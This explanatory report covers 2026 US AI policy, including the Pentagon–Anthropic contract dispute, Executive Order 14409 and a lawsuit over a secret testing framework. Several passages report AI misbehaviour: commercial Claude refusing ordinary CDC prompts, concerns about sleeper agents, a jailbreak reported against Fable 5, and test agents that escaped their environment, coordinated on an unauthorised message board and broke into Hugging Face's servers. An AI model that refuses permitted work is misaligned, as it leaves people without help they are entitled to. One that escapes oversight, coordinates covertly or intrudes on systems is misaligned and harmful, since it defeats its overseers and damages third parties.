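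The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then tried to turn the principles into a contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts. Under the March 2026 draft, contractors would have had to make "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance. The government would also have received a licence to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose", a phrase close to the Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule. The June draft dropped the licence and the reference to DEI, but required contractors to "ensure" compliance rather than only make commercial efforts to do so. Contractors would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets under the June draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*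 (2026).

Under the June draft, the government could also test models without warning and keep its questions secret unless it used the results against a contractor. Secret questions are harder to train for, but they also make it harder for a company to know what officials consider ideological. A contractors' association objected that firms reselling other companies' models cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

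The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It calls only for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, but the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports reactions to the change. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, said "Hallelujah" and called the earlier requirement unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still try to coerce a vendor, though they had less room to do so than before.

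### Measuring political slant

In a 2025 study, the political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions, and collected about 180,000 judgments. Respondents, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left. They saw a left slant in one widely used model's answers to 24 of the 30 questions. They rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and xAI's as the next most, although xAI advertises its neutrality. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant.

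In November 2025 Anthropic used a different method, giving models 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and having Claude judge whether the two answers were equally helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Small differences between the leading models mean little because Anthropic designed the test and its own model graded the answers, but the gap between Llama 4 and the others is harder to dismiss.

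OpenAI tested its models for political bias in October 2025 with about 500 prompts, many deliberately provocative, on 100 topics. It reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than its predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any. The second figure covers all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with politics, so it is a poor measure of how the model answers a question on abortion.

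The results depend heavily on the questions. The Americans in Westwood's study rated DeepSeek's models as close to neutral on American politics. CAISI asked about subjects that matter to Beijing and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The results also depend on the answer format. Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models often answer differently when forced to choose from a list of political opinions than when they can write freely.

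These tests can show whether a model treats opposing requests alike, how users perceive its answers, and whether a new version does better than the last, but not what a neutral answer would be. If someone asks whether fraud changed the result of the 2020 presidential election, the true answer is no, and many voters will consider that partisan. A model that took a position between the two sides might look more neutral, but it would violate the truth-seeking principle.

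A score also cannot show why a model leans one way. The order forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, but a slant may come unintentionally from the training text or from the people who rated the model's answers. To tell whether a slant was intentional, an agency would need the system prompt and an account of the training, which the budget office's guidance lets agencies request but does not require.

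## The Pentagon and Anthropic dispute limits on military use, 2025 to 2026

In late 2025, a dispute began over the terms that Anthropic sets for the government's use of its model, Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without a human decision. The Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025, wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". When talks failed, the government barred Anthropic from federal work and named it a supply chain risk. One federal court has since struck down most of those measures, while another has upheld a parallel one.

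### Training, monitoring and contracts

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, monitor its use with separate software, or write limits into the contract. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described all three in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version of Claude had different limits from Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers that the Pentagon had used since March 2025.

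| Kind of limit | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | What Anthropic could do after delivering Claude Gov |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained behaviour | Training to follow human values and intentions | Training adapted to government work | Nothing, unless the department accepted a new version |
| Safeguards that watch use | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene | Nothing, because it cannot see the scores |
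| Contract terms | Full usage policy | Fewer restrictions, but including the two disputed ones | Object, sue or stop supplying new versions |

The two disputed limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered. If a military unit had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably have learned of it from a contractor or a newspaper. The contract allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

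In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. The refusals came from limits built into the model, whereas a contract would not have stopped the agency's staff from getting an answer.

At a hearing in May 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas asked why Anthropic could not build its limit on autonomous warfare into the model. The company's lawyer replied that this was not currently possible, Courthouse News reported. It is difficult partly because the same request can be part of a permitted use or a prohibited one. For example, a request to label vehicles in a photograph does not show whether a soldier will check the labels before anyone fires a missile.

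### From negotiation to blacklist

Relations were good at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. In the autumn they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop all but a few, and eventually refused to lift those on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

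In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract through which the department bought AI services, requiring each to allow "any lawful use". The rule appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was trading draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Their emails stayed polite, but the argument reached the press, and Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would name it a supply chain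 risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as writing advertisements.

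The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. The department relied on section 3252, a defence procurement provision, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### The case for "any lawful use"

The department's argument about authority applies even if Anthropic is trustworthy. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the military may do, but voters have no such control over a software company. If every supplier added its own rules, a commander might have to follow several definitions of "surveillance" in one operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said it could not expect to become part of military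 systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

As a practical example, Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to a limit if the department called them in real time. The offer was a concession, but a commander under missile attack has no time to call the company.

The department also argued that it could not safely depend on a supplier it distrusted. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that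 the company did not object to that use.

The worry about black boxes has a serious basis. Jack Clark told Congress that Anthropic's specialists would need a month to check an outside model for a sleeper agent. If so, ordinary acceptance tests could miss a hidden behaviour. But this risk applies to every supplier's models, and Anthropic's openness about its limits gives little reason to think it would secretly add others.

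### The case for Anthropic's two limits

Amodei argued for Anthropic that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where mistakes could kill people. He wrote that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behaved and failed, and did not second-guess the department's expertise in running operations. A tyre manufacturer may similarly refuse to certify its truck tyres for aircraft, even if that use is legal. The Pentagon's own 2020 principles also required its AI to be reliable.

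The department could answer that it tests its weapons and can judge their reliability itself. Evidence could in principle settle that disagreement, and the limit could end once a model passed the tests. Neither side was well placed to judge alone, because Anthropic knew more about Claude and the department knew more about the battlefield.

The dispute over surveillance was mainly about the law. Anthropic said AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". An agency might lawfully buy records of where millions of phones have been. Human analysts could study only a few of these records, but a model could work through them all and list everyone who regularly visited a particular church or attended protests. Each step might be legal even though Congress had never considered the result. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about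 Americans than its user intended.

This is a good reason to change the law, but a weaker reason to let a company decide the matter for the whole government, because Anthropic has no special claim to say how much surveillance Americans should accept. However, Anthropic did not need that authority to decline to take part, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers were among those who filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), so military opinion was not all on Hegseth's side.

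### The August judgment

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, deciding them without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. Her ruling covered Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Lin found all three. Michael's memorandum said that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. Lin rejected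 this because the department had accepted stricter terms for two years without seeing a security risk. She also concluded that signing would not have prevented the government's response, because the government had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said.

In that last argument, the department described a danger in Claude's training, but the contract change it demanded would not have removed that danger. Anthropic could have accepted "all lawful uses" and still hidden something in the next version of Claude.

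Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes away a protected interest. The company had lost its reputation and its right to compete for government work without notice or a chance to respond. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during combat, but the company had no means of doing so, and a hearing could have corrected this basic mistake. The department cited no emergency that would have justified skipping the hearing.

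Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, secretly insert a harmful function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that the law is aimed at covert acts, and that Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also found procedural failures:

- Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.
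- His letters to Congress left out the discussion of alternatives that the law required.
- Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment, although the regulations assigned that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin wrote that this left "trust" as the only factor unique to Anthropic. The concession badly weakened the case for singling out one company, but it offers little reassurance about the others, because the department relies on several developers' models and cannot fully inspect any of them for hidden behaviour.

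Lin thought the government's other conduct contradicted its claims. Three days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to use a law for companies essential to national defence. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

The ruling did not require the department to buy Claude or to accept a supplier's limits. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She did not decide whether Claude was fit for autonomous warfare or how much surveillance the law should allow. The government won on some of the claims, including Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

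### The September judgment

Challenges under the 2018 act go instead to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court declined to suspend the designation under the act. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

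On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the result depended largely on a broader definition. The majority held that, under the 2018 act, the risk can come from "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even without a bad motive. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

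In April the judges had asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, as the law firm Jones Walker reported. The company answered that it had no remote "kill switch", which addressed only what happens after delivery. The majority relied on Anthropic's influence before delivery, since the company shapes each new version through training and the department could not use systems that stayed "trapped in amber". At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

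The two courts also disagreed about speech and notice. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Hegseth's ultimatum on 24 February was about the contract, which supports that finding, but Michael's complaints about the press support Lin's reading. The majority also held that any error in notice was harmless because the department later sent Anthropic its evidence, considered the company's reply and rejected it in June.

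Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive because it appears in the act beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

Her warning identifies the decision's main weakness. Every developer shapes its model's behaviour through training, so on the majority's reading almost any developer could present the same kind of risk. The secretary must still find that the risk is significant, but judges who defer to that finding will seldom overturn it. Anthropic petitioned the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, saying the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Pentagon declined to comment on the pending case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on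 Pentagon Label* (2026).

The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

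For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling removes the government-wide ban and the ban on unrelated business. But a contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude than to separate its military and civilian work. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider eliminating Anthropic's products entirely.

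### Other suppliers and Congress

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the agreement allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI also said it would run its models in the cloud and keep control of its safeguards. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that this "safety layer" was "safety theater". He had a commercial reason to criticise OpenAI, since Anthropic had lost the Pentagon as a customer that day. But the arrangement does seem inconsistent with the department's complaint, because safeguards that a supplier operates could block a request during an operation, which Anthropic's contract terms could not do.

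The department's other response was to avoid depending on one company. Claude had been its only model integrated into classified systems in this way. Michael said in May that the department would "never again" be "single-threaded" on one model, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Having several suppliers reduces the harm if one withdraws, and it lets the department reject a contract without calling the company a threat. It also weakens each supplier's bargaining power, so limits that only one developer wants are unlikely to last. Trump's June memorandum went further by prohibiting suppliers from disabling or restricting military systems.

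Allowing "any lawful use" makes the law the main limit on military AI, which leaves Congress to decide what that limit should be. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed banning federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which covers killing without human authorisation, mass surveillance of Americans and nuclear launches. Such a law would answer the department's best argument, because elected officials would set the limits and the same limits would apply to every supplier. A secret breach would still be hard to detect, as Deeks's work on the double black box suggests.

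Lawmakers worried about both too few limits on AI and too many. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on 16 April, Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, raised concerns about the use of AI in the war with Iran. John McGuire, a Republican, feared that a model might judge a lethal action immoral and prevent American forces from taking it. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would put "common sense guardrails" in place, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Spencer Overton, a law professor, told the members that voters looked to them, not to companies, for protection.

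McGuire's fear is about trained behaviour, which an "any lawful use" clause would not change. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control show that such a failure is possible, although the agency was using a commercial model that had not been adapted to its work. The department can test for refusals before it accepts a model, and developers can retrain a model that refuses too often. But training that makes a model less likely to refuse a lawful strike may also make it less likely to refuse an unlawful one, and whether a strike is lawful often depends on facts that the model cannot check.

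## Classified model testing and withheld findings, 2026

During its first year, the second Trump administration relied on CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers to learn what new models could do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. By the end of June the president had ordered a classified testing process, and the government had forced two models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third model.

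### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announcement of 7 April 2026 reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

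Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to fix their systems before less careful developers built similar models. Although Anthropic limited access to the model, it published a 244-page model card, the first it had issued for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

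Anthropic also published technical details of some flaws that already had patches. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the text by April. This let Anthropic prove later that it had known about a flaw, without helping anyone exploit it in the meantime.

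Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and found a clear advance, especially in attacks with many steps, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* gives a success rate of 73% on expert-level hacking puzzles. In May a newer version completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a network, in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, which no model had done before, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In the April tests, the testers gave the model access to vulnerable networks and told it to attack, so the results do not show what it could do against an alert defender.

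The announcement alarmed officials in Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The evidence was hard to dismiss as marketing because programmers had patched real flaws the model found and a foreign government had tested the model.

Flaws took much longer to fix than to find. Anthropic said in its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Under coordinated disclosure, a backlog of this size could keep many of the details secret for a long time.

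### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) says the administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, and that Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* cites press reports that officials had first planned to have 90 days with each model, and that cutting this to 30 was critical to winning the industry's support.

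The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives the agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work on a classified benchmarking process, which measures how well models can hack. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials.
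3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The framework must include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order separately created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The White House launched it in July under the name GOLD EAGLE.

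The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although many news reports described them as a review before public release. If a developer plans to give its model to banks and power companies on 1 September, the government can have it from 2 August. The order sets no date for public release. Just Security points out that the government and a developer could restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely, and that the order does not define who qualifies as one.

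The order also states that the section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The president conceded little with this clause because, as Just Security argues, he could not lawfully have imposed a licence without a statute, and the order cites none.

Under Biden's order, any developer could calculate whether it had to report. Trump's order is voluntary and gives the government access to the model itself, which is far more useful to a tester than a company's report. It also bases coverage on what a model can do instead of its size, which addresses one of the main objections to Biden's threshold. But the score is classified, so a developer has to ask the NSA whether its model is covered.

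The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into networks would not meet the definition. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from safety, including alignment with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It warns that the voluntary process will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

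The NSA has the expertise to judge a model's hacking ability, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it may prefer to keep a powerful model from others. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role.

### The export order that took two models offline

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work.

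At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either version, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit, says the government gave the company 90 minutes to comply and had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

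Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Officials had described a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, but only verbally. The company argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that withdrawing a model over a narrow one would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

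The finding came from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. Fable 5 had therefore added almost no danger under the marginal-risk test that NTIA had applied to open weights.

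The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models became available again on 1 July, although Mythos 5 was still limited to selected organisations. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

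Most of the detailed account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in minimising the problem. The government may have had evidence that it did not share, but it has published none, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials prevented a serious danger or misread a routine result. The decision also hurt security by keeping Mythos 5 from defenders until 26 June, when the government let a group of American organisations use it again.

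According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The known dispute was about whether users could get past a safeguard, not about whose values the model followed. Readers could take Lutnick's remark to mean that the government had also approved the model's values.

Anthropic did not object in principle to government power over releases, but it wanted Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would have scored low on at least the first measure. With a published scale,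 the company and the government would have had specific criteria to argue about in June.

### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the export order. At the government's request, it first gave access to only a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone at once. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, which took place the next day.

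Think tanks on the right and left concluded that the United States now in effect licensed frontier models. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto licensing or preapproval system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. It also cited the Pentagon's supply chain dispute with Anthropic as a reason to distrust the administration's motives, but accepted that the export order itself may have been legitimate.

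"Licensing" describes the practical effect fairly well but makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it was. A licensing system normally has published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. OpenAI instead received a request, and presumably wanted very much to avoid a letter like Anthropic's. Both episodes happened before the agencies had finished the framework, so they are evidence of the government's bargaining power, not of how the framework works.

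The delay lasted only 13 days, and a government that had just learned of a large jump in hacking ability could reasonably want time to warn people. But Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases and exports threaten to slow American companies and help Chinese ones. Preventing misuse was thus a reason to delay the release and staying ahead of rivals was a reason not to, though officials call both goals national security.

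### A framework for participants only

The agencies met their August deadline. On 4 August the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that these companies agreed to the arrangement and that the government would not publish it.

Outsiders therefore do not know the framework's terms, who has joined or who counts as a trusted partner. They know only a little about its coverage from reporting, such as that it exempted open-weight models at first. It was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unanswered whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction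 could affect Britain's AISI, which helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

The White House has not fully explained the secrecy and declined to comment to Axios. Axios noted that the order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the framework to be published. One official reportedly said that the material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

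In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of the download site Hugging Face. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, independent organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. They read about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that some 700 took part in the attack. The incident made the government's silence about its own tests more awkward. The public learned a good deal about this failure within about six weeks, but could not learn whether the government's tests look for such behaviour.

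### The freedom-of-information suit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau for the framework. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington.

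The suit avoids the strongest arguments for secrecy because Protect Democracy states in the Complaint that it does not want classified information, including the benchmarks and thresholds. It asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the process and criteria for granting access. It argued that the request was urgent because companies release new models every few weeks, and because Congress had to decide, without having seen the programme's terms, whether to renew legal protections that GOLD EAGLE depends on.

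On 15 September the two sides told the court that they had narrowed the request to four categories of document. But on 30 October the government refused to release anything, which The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported as a refusal despite the September agreement. The letter came with an index that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

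| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified national-security information. The government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with an official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been imprecise, but a judge will probably want to know which explanation is correct.

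Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act protects what companies tell the government about cyber threats and defences, so it seems a poor fit for rules the government itself adopted. Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, fits the messages about partners better, because the government says it took the partners' names from developers' confidential customer lists.

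Exemption 5 protects internal advice and deliberation. The government has a stronger claim to it for a draft order than for a finished framework that officials have already shown to outside companies. The government cited the draft order as its record on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The published order mentions only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws, so the public still does not know which law supports either programme.

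The government also claimed it could not release even part of any record. Courts routinely order agencies to release documents with the sensitive passages removed, and the intelligence surveillance court's published opinions show that this can work for highly secret programmes. The index lists no document setting out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although that was one of the four categories. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

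### The coalition's objections and a proposal for outside assessors

More than two dozen organisations asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity, which both favour light regulation. Americans for Prosperity's sister foundation had attacked Biden's reporting requirement, so the group's support for the letter suggests that opponents of regulation also dislike secret rules.

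The coalition argued that secret rules are inconsistent with democratic values and would erode public trust in the government, and that Congress should see the framework. It also warned that secrecy could entrench the largest developers. A company that has read the framework can plan its testing and launch dates around the government's review, while a competitor that hasn't may not learn that its model is covered until late in development. The largest developers also helped shape the policy. Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with the government while officials developed the order's approach.

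The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical government that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but the example is useful because the Democrats might never find out under the present arrangement.

In October Mingyan Liu proposed two changes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu's main concern is that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and do not depend on developers for funding, would assess the evaluations. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final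 decision.

This would help catch technical errors without publishing the benchmark. The centres are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department sponsors those that Liu names. They would be well placed to report that a test was badly designed, but might be less willing to say that the NSA wanted a model withheld for its own use.

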